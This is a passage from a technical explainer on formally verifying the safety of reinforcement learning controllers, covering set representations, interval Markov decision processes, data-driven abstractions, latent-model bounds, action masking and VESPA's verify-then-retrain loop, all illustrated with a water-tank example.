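Intervals for each variable together describe a box, which doesn't capture relationships between the variables. Suppose a pump moves water between two tanks whose levels always add up to 10 metres. If the first level is between 4 and 6 metres, so is the second. The box that covers both levels includes the pair (6, 6), which can't occur because the levels would add up to 12 metres.

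Rotation makes the problem worse. If a system turns a square by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the square. If a program replaces the set with such a box at every step, then after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, even though the true set has made one full turn and is back where it started.

A zonotope avoids both errors. It consists of a centre c and a list of directions g₁, g₂, … and contains all points

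c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …, with each e between −1 and 1

A zonotope can represent the two tanks with only the centre (5, 5) and the direction (1, −1), which keeps the total at 10. A program can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and directions. But cutting a zonotope along a line, for instance where a policy changes its action, may leave a shape that is no longer a zonotope.

Polyhedra can be cut this way. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, but the list can grow at every step. Template polyhedra limit this growth by fixing the directions of the faces in advance, so the program only has to find how far the set extends in each direction. Boxes are the simplest template, and octagons add diagonal faces.

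Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared boxes, octagons and polyhedra on a policy that controls a car's distance from the car ahead. They divided one region of states into pieces within which the policy's action probabilities varied little, which took 450 boxes, 334 octagons or 25 polyhedra with directions chosen to follow the policy's boundaries. In their tests with random policies, however, fewer pieces did not always lead to better safety results.

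### When behaviour is random

The deletion procedure treats a successor with a one-in-a-million probability the same as a certain one, so it deletes every state and action when the disturbance is unbounded. For a probabilistic requirement, the abstraction must record how likely each successor is.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* bounds the failure probability of controllers with faulty hardware. In its experiments, each action has a 20% chance of being carried out twice. If the policy picks a single action throughout a piece of a region, that piece therefore leads to one box with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The system could be in any of the region's pieces, so the method considers all of them and keeps the worst result. This gives a finite Markov decision process whose highest failure probability is an upper bound on the real one. Computing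 bounds over 7 steps took about 50 minutes for a pendulum and about 30 minutes for a cart-pole. Fifty rounds of refinement on the pendulum lowered the bounds for many start regions and increased the number of abstract states from about 160,000 to 225,000.

The probability of a transition often varies within a cell. Suppose the tank's disturbance is uniformly distributed and the agent fills the tank when the level is between 8.7 and 8.8 metres. At 8.7 metres the tank cannot overflow, but just below 8.8 metres it overflows with a probability of almost 1/6. An interval Markov decision process records this range, 0 to 1/6, instead of a single probability.

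To bound the failure probability, the program assumes the worst values in these ranges. Let V₀(z) be 1 if z is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a safe symbol z under a given action, the bound for k steps is

V_k(z) = max Σ p(z′) V_{k−1}(z′)

where the maximum is over all probabilities p that lie within the recorded ranges and add up to 1. An unsafe symbol keeps the value 1. The maximum is easy to find. The program gives each successor its minimum probability, then hands out the rest to the most dangerous successors first.

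In the example, the next level is between 9.4 and 9.7 with probability 1/3 to 1/2, between 9.7 and 10 with probability exactly 1/2, and above 10 with probability 0 to 1/6. The minimum probabilities sum to 5/6, and the remaining 1/6 goes to overflow. If the chance of a later failure is at most 1% from the first range and 2% from the second, the bound on the failure probability is 1/3 × 0.01 + 1/2 × 0.02 + 1/6, or about 0.18.

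Bacci and Parker apply this to policies that choose actions at random. They compute the lowest and highest probability of each action across a region, and split the region if the gap is too wide. They prove by induction on the number of steps that the true failure probability is never above the computed one. To save time, their program can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it. The table shows the upper bounds on failure for a bouncing ball that must not come to rest (20 steps, from the larger of two sets of start states) and for the distance-keeping car (7 steps).

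| Task | Shape | Bound without merging | Minutes | Bound with merging | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | boxes | 0.006 | 91 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | octagons | 0 | 111 | 0 | 33 |
| Car | boxes | 0.040 | 176 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Car | octagons | 0.031 | 152 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car | other polyhedra | 0.038 | 113 | 0.47 | 70 |

With octagons, the method proves that the ball policy cannot fail within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 for the same policy comes entirely from coarse boxes and merging. A high bound from this method is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous, and the simplest remedy may be to use a different shape. The more flexible polyhedra gave the worst results with merging, probably because, as Bacci and Parker suggest, they grouped large areas that eventually overlapped the unsafe region. The horizons are also short. In three hours, the program could typically analyze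 at most 7 steps for the car and 6 for a pendulum.

### When the dynamics come from data

All of these computations require knowing where an action leads. Coppola (2026), in *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees*, points out that traditional abstraction methods require complete knowledge of the system, while engineers often have plenty of data but a poor model. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the same reason for building abstractions from recorded transitions.

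A finite record covers only some of the levels in a cell, so the program needs an assumption about the levels in between. The usual one is a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast nearby states can move apart. With the same action and the same disturbance, two states at a distance r lead to states at most L × r apart. In the tank L is 1. (*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists an alternative for linear systems, where the dynamics are known and only the distribution of the disturbance is not.)

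*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns such records into an interval Markov decision process. Suppose the tank has 1-metre cells and a filling step from 4.5 metres ended at 5.6. With the same disturbance, any other starting level between 4 and 5 would have ended within half a metre of that, between 5.1 and 6.1. This range overlaps two cells without lying entirely within either. The tool therefore counts the sample towards the upper limit on the probability of reaching each cell, but not towards either lower limit. It then widens the limits with a standard confidence interval for proportions, to allow for unrepresentative samples.

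The widening has a large effect on the safety bound. Suppose an action is sampled 1,000 times in one cell and never comes near an overflow. The tank has ten cells, two actions and twelve possible successors, so there are 240 probabilities to estimate. For all 240 ranges to be right with 99.9% confidence, the upper limit on the probability that this action causes an overflow has to be about 1.3% per step. If the same limit applies at every step, the upper bound on the probability of an overflow within 100 steps is 73%, even if the real tank never overflows. With 100,000 samples per action and cell, this 100-step bound falls to about 1.3%.

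*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the upper limits on transition probabilities can never reach zero, because a transition missing from a finite record may still be possible. The deletion procedure would then remove every state-action pair. Such data can support a bound on the probability of failure over a limited time, but not a worst-case proof.

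Badings and colleagues tested how the number of samples per cell and action affects the guaranteed lower bounds on the probability of success. The bounds hold with 99.9% confidence.

| Task | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control, one variable | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| Temperature control, four variables | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
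| Underpowered car reaching a hilltop | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |

The policies did well in simulation throughout, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the estimation. Part of the shortfall arises because the worst-case calculation can assign a little probability to each of many unlikely cells, and these amounts add up. Badings and colleagues also estimate a limit for whole blocks of cells, which raises the bound in the first row from 0.548 to 0.800 with 100,000 samples but makes little difference in most of their other tests.

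The four-variable task has 20,736 cells and 16 actions, so taking 100,000 samples for each cell-action pair requires 33 billion transitions. Only a fast simulator can supply that many. Sampling on real equipment would also require taking risky actions, such as filling a nearly full tank, to learn their effects.

Nazeri and colleagues reduce the number of probabilities by estimating each variable separately. With κ intervals per variable and n variables, the number of stored values falls from 2κ²ⁿ to 2nκⁿ⁺¹ per action. For a robot with four state variables, this cut memory use from about 80 gigabytes to 3.4. The older method ran out of memory on that task, while the new one guaranteed a success probability of 87% from 25,000 samples per pair, with 95% confidence. The new method requires the random disturbances of the different variables to be independent, which would not hold if, for example,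 one gust of wind both pushed a drone sideways and tilted it.

A program can also learn a model of the dynamics and allow for its errors. Yang and colleagues widen the predicted set at each step by a bound on the model's error. If predictions for the tank can be wrong by 0.1 metres, filling from "very high" leads to a level between 8.6 and 11.4 metres, and the safe thresholds move inward to 1.4 and 8.6 metres. The error bound holds only with a certain probability at each step. If that probability is 99.9%, their analysis gives a probability of about 90% that the bound holds for 100 steps in a row.

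### The model has to cover the real system

Every result in this section assumes that the model's set of possible next states includes the real next state or, if the model gives ranges of probabilities, that the real probabilities fall within them. The first step of the proof for the surviving pairs used this assumption. If the real system does something the model excludes, the proof does not cover what happens afterwards.

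Estimating the model from data replaces this assumption with others. The 99.9% confidence level in the tests by Badings and colleagues accounts for samples that are unrepresentative by chance, but not for a Lipschitz constant that is too small. Suppose a second inlet opens as soon as the tank reaches 6.4 metres. Two levels a centimetre apart can then lead to very different results, and no Lipschitz constant applies. Samples taken only at 6.5 metres, the centre of the cell, would not reveal the jump. The samples must also come from the same conditions as later use, so data from a dry summer may not be valid for a wet winter.

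A finer grid cannot correct a wrong model, and it can remove a margin that was compensating for the error. If the real disturbance reaches 0.5 metres, the highest threshold certified with 0.1-metre cells is no longer safe. The highest thresholds from the 2-metre and 0.5-metre grids, 8 and 8.5, remain safe only because their cell edges happen to fall far enough below 8.7.

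## Symbolic states learned from data

An engineer can divide the tank's level into cells by hand because the level is a single number. An agent that sees the tank only through a camera receives an image instead. An 84 by 84 greyscale image has 7,056 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range in two would create 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ cells, and no simple condition on individual pixels corresponds to "the level is above 8 metres". Researchers therefore train a neural network to assign each image to a symbolic state.

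The proof for the surviving state-action pairs relied on the program having the correct current cell and a complete list of possible next cells. When a network forms its own cells, the current cell is correct by definition, because it is whatever the network outputs. But the program then has to estimate how the system moves between cells, so its list of next cells may be incomplete. When a network instead detects predicates with a fixed meaning, such as "the robot is holding scissors", the current cell can also be wrong, because the network can get the predicate wrong.

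### Latent states and the bisimulation bound

An encoder is a network that maps concrete states to learned symbolic states, called latent states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, trained encoders on runs of already trained policies. Each encoder turns a state into a string of bits, 9 for the cart-pole and 16 for a simulated moon lander, which allows at most 512 and 65,536 latent states, respectively. Other networks estimate the reward and the probability of each next latent state. Together, the networks define a finite Markov decision process that PRISM and similar programs can check. Training also produces a copy of the policy that picks its actions from the latent state alone, and in the tests this copy eventually received about as much reward as the original.

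Some of the bits hold labels such as "unsafe", which a known function computes from the concrete state, so no latent state mixes safe and unsafe states. The encoder must learn to use the remaining bits, and it can fail to do so. On the cart-pole, it used only two latent states when the recorded steps were sampled uniformly. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by sampling steps from rarely used latent states more often.

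Two averages measure how well the latent model matches the real system. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the model's. The transition loss L_P compares their probability distributions over the next latent state. The real system's distribution depends on the concrete state s, while the model's depends only on α(s). L_P is the average distance between these two distributions, measured as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of latent states.

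This loss can be large even for a sensible division. If levels are spread evenly across the tank's "middle" cell, from 4 to 6 metres, and the disturbance is uniformly distributed, filling leads to "high" half the time, so the best single estimate of that probability is 0.5. But filling never leads to "high" from a level below 4.7 metres and always does from one above 5.3. On average, the true probability at a given level differs from the estimate by 0.425. The hand-made grid avoided this error because it listed both "middle" and "high" as possible successors and assigned no probabilities to them.

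The losses limit how differently the model and the real system can behave. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of bisimilar states. Exact bisimilarity is rare in continuous systems, so researchers use a bisimulation distance, which is 0 for bisimilar states and grows as their behaviour diverges. For labels, the bound is

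average distance between s and α(s) ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ)

The same bound applies to the average error in the model's discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state. Discounting gives later failures less weight.

Most of the transition losses that Delgrange and colleagues measured were between 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.2, the bound exceeds 1 for any discount factor above 0.83, which makes it useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. To keep the error below 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99, the transition loss would have to be about 0.0001. The real losses may be lower than the measured ones, because the estimate counts any randomness in the latent model as error. About 33,400 steps are enough to estimate both losses to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, so sampling isn't the obstacle.

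### Why the average weakens when the policy changes

Both losses are averages over the states that the policy visits. With a threshold of 5 metres, the tank's level settles between 3.7 and 6.3 metres, and a model trained on this data can predict every recorded step well. If the drain valve jams at 8 metres, the data does not show it. An update that moves the threshold to 8.5 metres takes the agent to levels for which the model has no training data, and the measured loss does not include any errors the model makes there.

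Rarely visited regions have almost the same problem. If the old policy spends one step in 10,000 in a region where the model is completely wrong, the region adds only 0.0001 to the transition loss. If the new policy spends half its time there, the region adds 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for any two concrete states that share a latent state, but this bound includes the inverse of how often the policy visits each state. A state visited once in 10,000 steps therefore multiplies the bound by at least 10,000.

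The guarantee covers only the latent copy of the policy that produced the data. An engineer can measure the losses again after an update, but only by running the new policy, and on real equipment the tank may overflow during the measurement. To approve an update in advance, the engineer needs a bound for the new policy that uses only data from the old one.

### Two ways an update can go wrong

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, derived such a bound for policies that stay close to the old one. They use "safe" to refer to return, as in the offline work on safe policy improvement. They start from two failures that can occur when an agent learns a policy, an encoder and a model together.

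The first is a wrong prediction outside the visited trajectories. In their example, an agent usually follows a route that ends in a reward of 1 at every step. The current policy almost never takes another action, which leads to a region where every reward is negative. Errors there barely affect the losses, so the model may wrongly assign a reward of 20 to a state in that region. The best policy according to the model then goes straight to that state.

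They call the second failure a confounding policy update. From the start, the agent moves to one state with probability 1 − ε and to another with probability ε, and the encoder gives both the same latent state. The agent nearly always takes the first of two actions. The second action earns 2 in the common state and −2/ε in the rare one. With ε = 0.1 the penalty is 20, and an agent that always takes the second action can expect

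0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2

before discounting, which is worse than the old policy. An agent that could distinguish the states would use the second action only in the common one and gain 1.8 on average from doing so.

Little in the data would lead the encoder to separate the two states. If the old policy tries the second action 1% of the time, it receives the reward of 2 in about nine of every 1,000 episodes and the penalty in about one. Under that policy, the second action makes the values of the two states differ by only 0.22. Merging them is therefore reasonable for the old policy and becomes harmful only when the policy changes. The deletion procedure would have removed the second action if the rare outcome had been unsafe.

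### Keeping the new policy close to the old one

The remedy in *Deep SPI* is to limit how much the probability of each action can change in one update. For a constant C between 1 and 2, the new policy π′ must satisfy

2 − C ≤ π′(a | s) / π(a | s) ≤ C

in every state s and for every action a that the old policy π might take there. It may not add new actions or drop old ones. With C = 1.1, an action with a probability of 0.5 can move to anything between 0.45 and 0.55. In the merged-state example, raising the second action from 1% to 50% takes at least 42 updates. If the agent collects new data before each update, the penalty appears more often as the probability rises, so the encoder has a chance to separate the states in time.

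Delgrange and colleagues prove that updates within this neighbourhood never reduce the return and converge to the best possible policy. They assume finitely many states and actions, an initial policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every state, data that cover every state, and an exact search for the best policy in each neighbourhood.

A second theorem covers learned models, including those of continuous systems. It assumes that episodes always end, that the discount factor is above 0.5, that nearby latent states behave similarly and that C is below 1/γ. The difference between the new policy's real return and its return in the model is then at most

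T × (L_R/γ + K L_P) / (1/D − γ)

Here T is the average episode length under the old policy, K limits how quickly values change between latent states, and D is the largest probability ratio in the update. The losses come from the old policy's data, so a program can compute the bound before the new policy runs. For γ = 0.99, the bound grows with D as follows:

| Largest ratio D | An action at 0.5 can rise to | Error bound, relative to no change |
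|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.005 | 0.5025 | 2 |
| 1.009 | 0.5045 | 9 |
| 1.01 | 0.505 | 101 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, an update that changes any action's probability by 1% makes the bound about 100 times larger. If the probability changes by a factor of more than 1/0.99, there is no bound.

A third theorem shows that the real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus an error term, provided that the encoder stays fixed during the update. If episodes last 100 steps, the bracket with the two losses equals 0.001 and D is 1.005, the error term is about 30. Rewards of at most 1 per step limit the return to 100, so the model would have to predict a gain of about 30 from a tiny change before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. The theorem shows which quantities to keep small, but with numbers like these it cannot certify an individual update.

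For a worst-case constraint there is a more basic difficulty. The convergence theorem needs a policy that gives every action some probability in every state, and such a policy will sooner or later fill the tank at 9.9 metres. A deterministic threshold policy has the opposite problem. Moving the threshold changes the probability of filling from 0 to 1 at some levels, which the neighbourhood forbids, so the threshold can never move. The error bound could still help with an expected-cost limit if the model predicted cost instead of reward. (Constrained policy optimisation also keeps each new policy close to the last, to control its estimate of cost.)

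### What the experiments measured

Enforcing the ratio limit exactly is hard for a neural network. The DeepSPI algorithm therefore builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that clips its objective to remove the incentive to push the ratio outside a chosen range. The ratio can still leave that range. DeepSPI subtracts the model's prediction errors from the estimated benefit of each action, so the clipping also applies to changes in the encoder.

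A small maze tests the merged-state problem. The agent sees only pixels and is sent at random down one of two corridors, the second with a probability of 0.2. At the end of either corridor, moving right gives a reward of 1. Moving up gives about 5 in the first corridor and about −47 in the second. PPO merged the two end states and always moved right, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI kept them separate and reached about 8, the value of the policy that moves up only in the first corridor. Both returns are medians of ten runs. PPO missed a better policy, but it did not make the harmful update, which would have reduced the return to −1.09.

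Delgrange and colleagues also trained agents on 57 Atari video games, with random repeats of the previous action to make the games less predictable. DeepSPI's combined scores were higher than those of PPO and of DeepMDP, an earlier method that uses the same two losses without restricting their effect on the policy. A game-by-game comparison of 61 games shows that DeepSPI improved on PPO in 41. DeepSPI's transition loss averaged 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses did not differ significantly. A DeepSPI run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO.

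A variant that trained the policy only on trajectories generated by the model had a lower median score than the baselines, so the model was more useful for helping to train the encoder than for replacing the real game. None of these tests included a safety constraint, so they provide no evidence about constraint violations.

### Learning to read predicates from violations

Latent states have no names, so it is hard to write rules about them. The alternative is to keep hand-written predicates and train a network to predict which of them hold in an image. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for puzzles. In their visual Sudoku, the agent sees a board of handwritten digits and fills one cell at a time. The predicates are statements such as "the top left cell contains a 1". The user supplies the rules of the puzzle and a precondition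 for each action. For example, the agent may write a 1 in a cell only if its row and column do not already contain a 1.

The method, NSAM, represents the possible readings of a board with a probabilistic circuit, a network of AND and OR gates with a probability on each input to an OR gate. A program builds the gates from the rules, so any reading that breaks a rule, such as one with two digits in the same cell, has a probability of exactly zero. A neural network computes the remaining probabilities from the image. For a 5 × 5 board, the circuit covers 125 predicates and 782 rule clauses. Building it can take time exponential in the number of predicates and rules, but this happens only once, and each later query takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

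After each move, the program records only whether the board broke a rule, and nobody labels the digits. The program then trains the network in three steps.

1. Add up the probabilities of all readings in which the action's precondition holds. The sum is the estimated probability that the action was allowed.
2. Compare this estimate with the recorded result.
3. Adjust the network to raise the estimate if the action was allowed and lower it if the action caused a violation.

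One violation can provide information about several actions. In a test with a single recorded violation, a standard method that penalises violations made only the violating action less likely, while NSAM made four related actions less likely.

To choose an action, the program takes the single most likely reading of the image and blocks every action whose precondition is false in that reading. This action mask is a simple form of shield. The other actions keep their relative probabilities. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removes the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

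Han and colleagues measured the share of training episodes with at least one violation. In the table, "PPO with penalty" adjusts a penalty on violations during training, and PLPG is an earlier method that learns a softer mask.

| Task | PPO | PPO with penalty | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing ten queens | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Visual Sudoku, 2 × 2 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
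| Visual Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

Across all 16 tasks, NSAM's violation rate was between 0.1% and 6.1%. The comparison with PPO mostly reflects the value of knowing the rules, since PPO has to discover them. A more informative test replaced the circuit with an ordinary network, which made learning highly unstable. Using images instead of exact board values raised the violation rate on the 2 × 2 board from 0.1% to 6.1%. On the 5 × 5 board, using images lowered both the violation rate and the final reward, which fell from 2.7 to 0.8.

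Even 2.5% means 250 episodes with violations in every 10,000, and Han and colleagues report that violations were more common early on, before the network had learned to read the board. The method needs some violations to learn from. Breaking a Sudoku rule does no harm, but for a tank, the examples would have to come from real overflows or a simulator. The labels also cover only the next step. In the tank with the jamming valve, filling from 7.5 metres leads to a legal level of at most 8.8, so the program would record the action as allowed, even though the tank may later overflow whatever the agent does. For such systems, the label would have to show whether the next state was in the safe set computed earlier, not just whether it was legal.

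### Reading safety rules in robot images

Some safety rules depend on predicates that no sensor measures. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against pointing a knife at a person. Its system, NEUPRO, takes safety rules from an expert and learns to evaluate them in photographs of a real robot. An existing vision model finds the objects, and a small network gives each relevant statement a truth value between 0 and 1.

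The system combines these values with arithmetic versions of the logical operations. It multiplies values for "and", subtracts a value from 1 for "not" and uses a smooth version of the maximum for "or". For example, if "the robot is holding scissors" has a value of 0.9 and "the scissors are close to a person" has 0.8, the rule that this combination is unsafe gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Every operation has a gradient, so the system can train the network from labels on whole rules, without labels for individual statements. After a warning, an engineer can see which statements triggered it.

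NEUPRO correctly classified 92% of scenes as safe or unsafe when it handled all seven kinds of scene together. Its accuracy on individual kinds ranged from 92% for pointing a dangerous object at someone to 100% for four others. Two general vision-language models reached at most 55% on the full set, even when their instructions included the rules, but they had not been trained on these scenes. Black-box classifiers trained separately for each kind of scene are a closer comparison, and their accuracy ranged from 79% to 98%.

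Ye and colleagues report that learned predicates stayed highly accurate on new objects and in new tasks. They also tested whether NEUPRO could combine a spatial relation with background knowledge, such as that holding a hard object like a cup above a laptop is unsafe, while holding a soft one like a towel there is safe. NEUPRO classified all the hard and soft objects correctly. One of the vision-language models got 96% of the soft objects right and none of the hard ones, so it was labeling almost everything safe.

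The evidence for individual predicates is weaker, because the researchers tested each one on only five images. A predicate that is right in only 55% of images still has a 5% chance of passing five independent tests. The experiments also tested only classification, and no robot used these predictions to learn or change a policy.

### When the network misreads a predicate

A correct rule gives no protection if the network supplies it with the wrong inputs. Suppose a network reads the tank's symbolic state from a camera image, and the agent uses the list of safe actions from the five-cell grid. At 9.5 metres the list permits only draining. If the network reports "high" instead of "very high", the list permits filling, which raises the level to at least 10.2 metres. The proof about the list still holds for the "high" cell, but the tank is in the "very high" cell.

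Misreading "very high" as "high" can cause an overflow, which is worse than the opposite error, where the agent drains early and loses some reward. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so we can't tell from NEUPRO's 92% how often it would miss a danger. Small error rates also add up over many steps, as they do in a learned dynamics model. The errors may not be independent either, since a stain on the lens can cause the same misreading at every step.

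The circuit in NSAM prevents some misreadings by excluding those that contradict the rules. It cannot detect a reading that is consistent but wrong, such as a 3 mistaken for a 5 on a board where either would be legal. Failing to detect an object is worse. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that NEUPRO has no information about objects that the vision model misses. If the model misses the person, the rule about scissors near people is not triggered, and the scene appears safe.

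Another approach is to take the network's uncertainty into account, which NSAM's mask does not do. If one reading has a probability of 55% and another 45%, the mask permits any action allowed under the first, even if it would break a rule under the second. The program already computes the total probability that an action is allowed, so it could require 99% before permitting it. This would help only if the network's probabilities were accurate, and too strict a limit could block every action. The arithmetic in NEUPRO needs similar care, because two statements with values of 0.7 multiply to 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would classify a scene as safe even though it rates both parts of the danger as likely.

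A worst-case proof is possible again if the reading error has a firm limit. If the camera's estimate of the tank's level is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres, a policy that fills below a reading of θ might fill at any true level below θ + 0.5. The range of safe thresholds then shrinks from 1.3–8.7 to 1.8–8.2. On a grid, the same method permits an action only if it is safe in every cell that the true state could be in. But a test set cannot establish such a limit for a neural network, because it shows how often large errors occurred, not how large they can get.

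The most dependable option is to avoid learning the critical predicate. In the 2021 latent models, the labels come from a known function, so the encoder does not have to infer whether the current state is unsafe. In the tank, a float switch at 8 metres could detect "very high" directly, with the camera used for everything else. No such switch exists for "a knife is pointing at a person", so that predicate has to be learned, and a measured error rate can at best support a probabilistic requirement.

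That error rate also depends on the policy, as the losses of a latent model do. A network tested on images from a tank that stays near 5 metres may perform badly at 9. Before approving an update that raises the threshold, an engineer would need test images of the fuller tank, perhaps collected while filling it under manual control.

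## Verifying each candidate policy before it replaces the old one

The simplest way to keep an unsafe update out of service is to check every new policy before using it. The old policy stays in control while a training program prepares a candidate, and a verifier, a program that tries to prove policies safe, checks the candidate. The work runs in a loop:

1. Train the current policy further to produce a candidate.
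2. Compute which states the system could reach under the candidate and compare them with the unsafe states.
3. If the candidate passes, put it into service. If it fails, keep the old policy.
4. After a failure, find the states from which the candidate goes wrong, train on them and return to step 2.

### Two candidates for the tank

Suppose the tank runs with a threshold of θ = 8 and training produces a candidate with θ = 8.5. As in the earlier refinement example, the verifier rejects this safe candidate when it uses whole 2-metre cells, and accepts it after splitting the "very high" cell at 8.5 metres. A false rejection is not dangerous, but here it would leave the average water level half a metre lower than the new threshold would. Retraining would also push the policy to avoid overflows that cannot happen.

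Training then produces the candidate θ = 9.2. This policy fills the tank at any level below 9.2 metres, so the water can reach 10.5 metres. Every level between 8.7 and 9.2 is a counterexample, because the policy fills the tank there and a large enough disturbance makes it overflow. These counterexamples are real, so the verifier rejects the candidate and the threshold stays at 8.5.

### Why decision trees suit boxes

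VESPA, König and colleagues' system, runs this loop for policies that are decision trees. A tree makes at most seven comparisons, each between one variable and a number, to reach one of at most 128 leaves, which gives the action. The states that lead to a leaf form a box, and the overlap of two boxes is also a box. The verifier can therefore divide a box of reachable states exactly into boxes with one action each. A neural network's boundary between two actions is usually diagonal or curved, so boxes can only approximate it.

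Let R₁ to R_L be the boxes of the L leaves and a₁ to a_L their actions. Let f̂ be a function that encloses all the possible next states of a box in a new box. If Sᵢ is the collection of boxes that the system can reach after i steps, the next collection is

Sᵢ₊₁ = Reduce { f̂(b ∩ Rⱼ, aⱼ) : b in Sᵢ, j = 1, …, L }

The verifier cuts each box along the leaves, applies each leaf's action to its piece and collects the results. "Reduce" drops duplicates and any box that lies inside another, provided their actions match. This saves memory without changing the verdict.

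For the tank at θ = 9.2, the leaves are 0 to 9.2 metres (fill) and 9.2 to 10 metres (drain). If the tank can start at any legal level, one step leads to the boxes [0.7, 10.5] and [7.9, 9.3]. The first box extends above 10 metres, so the proof fails at the first step.

On harder tasks the number of boxes grows, because each box can split into several pieces at every step and VESPA never merges boxes. The function f̂ also makes each box slightly too big. On CartPole the median excess was at most 0.02% of the true width per step, but a box that barely touches a neighbouring leaf produces an extra piece with an action the policy would not take. König and colleagues cut the start states behind a first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box passed the step at which the original proof had failed, so those violations were spurious.

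### Tracing a failure back in time

A state in which the pole has already fallen is useless for retraining, because no action can prevent the failure. VESPA therefore records the actions that led to each box. When a box leaves the safe set, VESPA takes the unsafe part and reverses the recorded actions one at a time, starting with the latest, to find a region of earlier states from which the policy can still learn to act differently.

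In the tank, the unsafe part runs from 10 to 10.5 metres. Reversing a filling step means subtracting 1 metre and a disturbance between −0.3 and 0.3, which gives 8.7 to 9.8. The policy fills only below 9.2, so the counterexample region is 8.7 to 9.2.

Tracing a failure back one step is enough for the tank, but on CartPole VESPA traces it back 10 steps, the best of four values that König and colleagues tried. In their other task, MountainCarContinuous, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. A failure appears only at the end and may result from one of the first actions, so VESPA traces it back all 200 steps.

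Other tools search for every state in which a neural network picks an unsafe action, without following the system through time. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact search took 6,352 seconds on one collision-avoidance task, while an approximate one found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. The approximate search is probably better for retraining, because the next verification can still find failures it misses, though that adds another round.

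### Where retraining episodes start

During retraining, VESPA draws the start state of each episode from a mixture:

D_mix = (1 − p) D₀ + (p/m) [ U(b₁) + … + U(b_m) ]

D₀ is the ordinary distribution of start states, b₁ to b_m are the counterexample regions, and U(b) is a uniform draw from region b. König and colleagues set p to 0.5, so half the episodes start in a counterexample region. The ordinary starts keep the policy from forgetting the rest of the task. Each counterexample region is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size, which matters because dangerous regions can be tiny.

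To see how much this helps in the tank example, suppose that ordinary episodes start at a random level between 0 and 10 metres and that the disturbance is uniformly distributed. At θ = 8.71, the first step of an ordinary episode overflows the tank about once in 120,000 episodes. If the episode starts between 8.70 and 8.71 metres, the first step overflows it about once in 120. Half of the retraining episodes start in that region, so the failure occurs about 500 times as often as with ordinary starts alone, which gives the training program far more data for correcting it.

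VESPA then applies PPO, the training method from the previous section. An episode that starts in the middle of the task runs only for the steps that remain. On CartPole, VESPA subtracts 100 from the reward when the agent first enters an unsafe state. Each round uses 100,000 steps of experience, compared with 50 million for the original CartPole training and 1 million for MountainCar. Retraining still optimises an average, so it cannot guarantee that the failures disappear. VESPA therefore has to verify the result again.

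### The acceptance rules

The rule for replacing the current policy differs between the tasks:

- **CartPole:** the verifier must prove the candidate safe for at least as many steps as the current policy. If the verifier runs out of memory after passing that depth, VESPA accepts the candidate, records the depth as a lower bound and ends the run.
- **MountainCar:** König and colleagues divide the start positions into 16,384 regions. The verifier must prove that the candidate reaches the goal from all of them, or from a strictly larger share than the current policy.

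VESPA discards a rejected candidate and retrains the current policy with a different random seed. It allows at most 11 rounds on CartPole and 5 on MountainCar.

Both rules compare the candidate with the current policy, so an accepted policy may still be unsafe. That is reasonable when the aim is to repair a faulty policy before anyone uses it, but a tank already in service needs a stricter rule that accepts only a complete proof. The MountainCar rule also uses only the total share of regions, so a candidate can pass by gaining proofs for many start positions while losing them for a few where the old policy was reliable. Neither rule includes the return, so a candidate can pass even if it performs much worse.

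### What VESPA achieved

To measure the value of the counterexamples, König and colleagues ran the same loop with only ordinary start states, keeping the verification and the acceptance rules.

| Measure | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean number of verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: runs with a proof for all 200 steps | none | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
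| CartPole: mean return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: start regions with a proof | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar: runs with a complete proof | none | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
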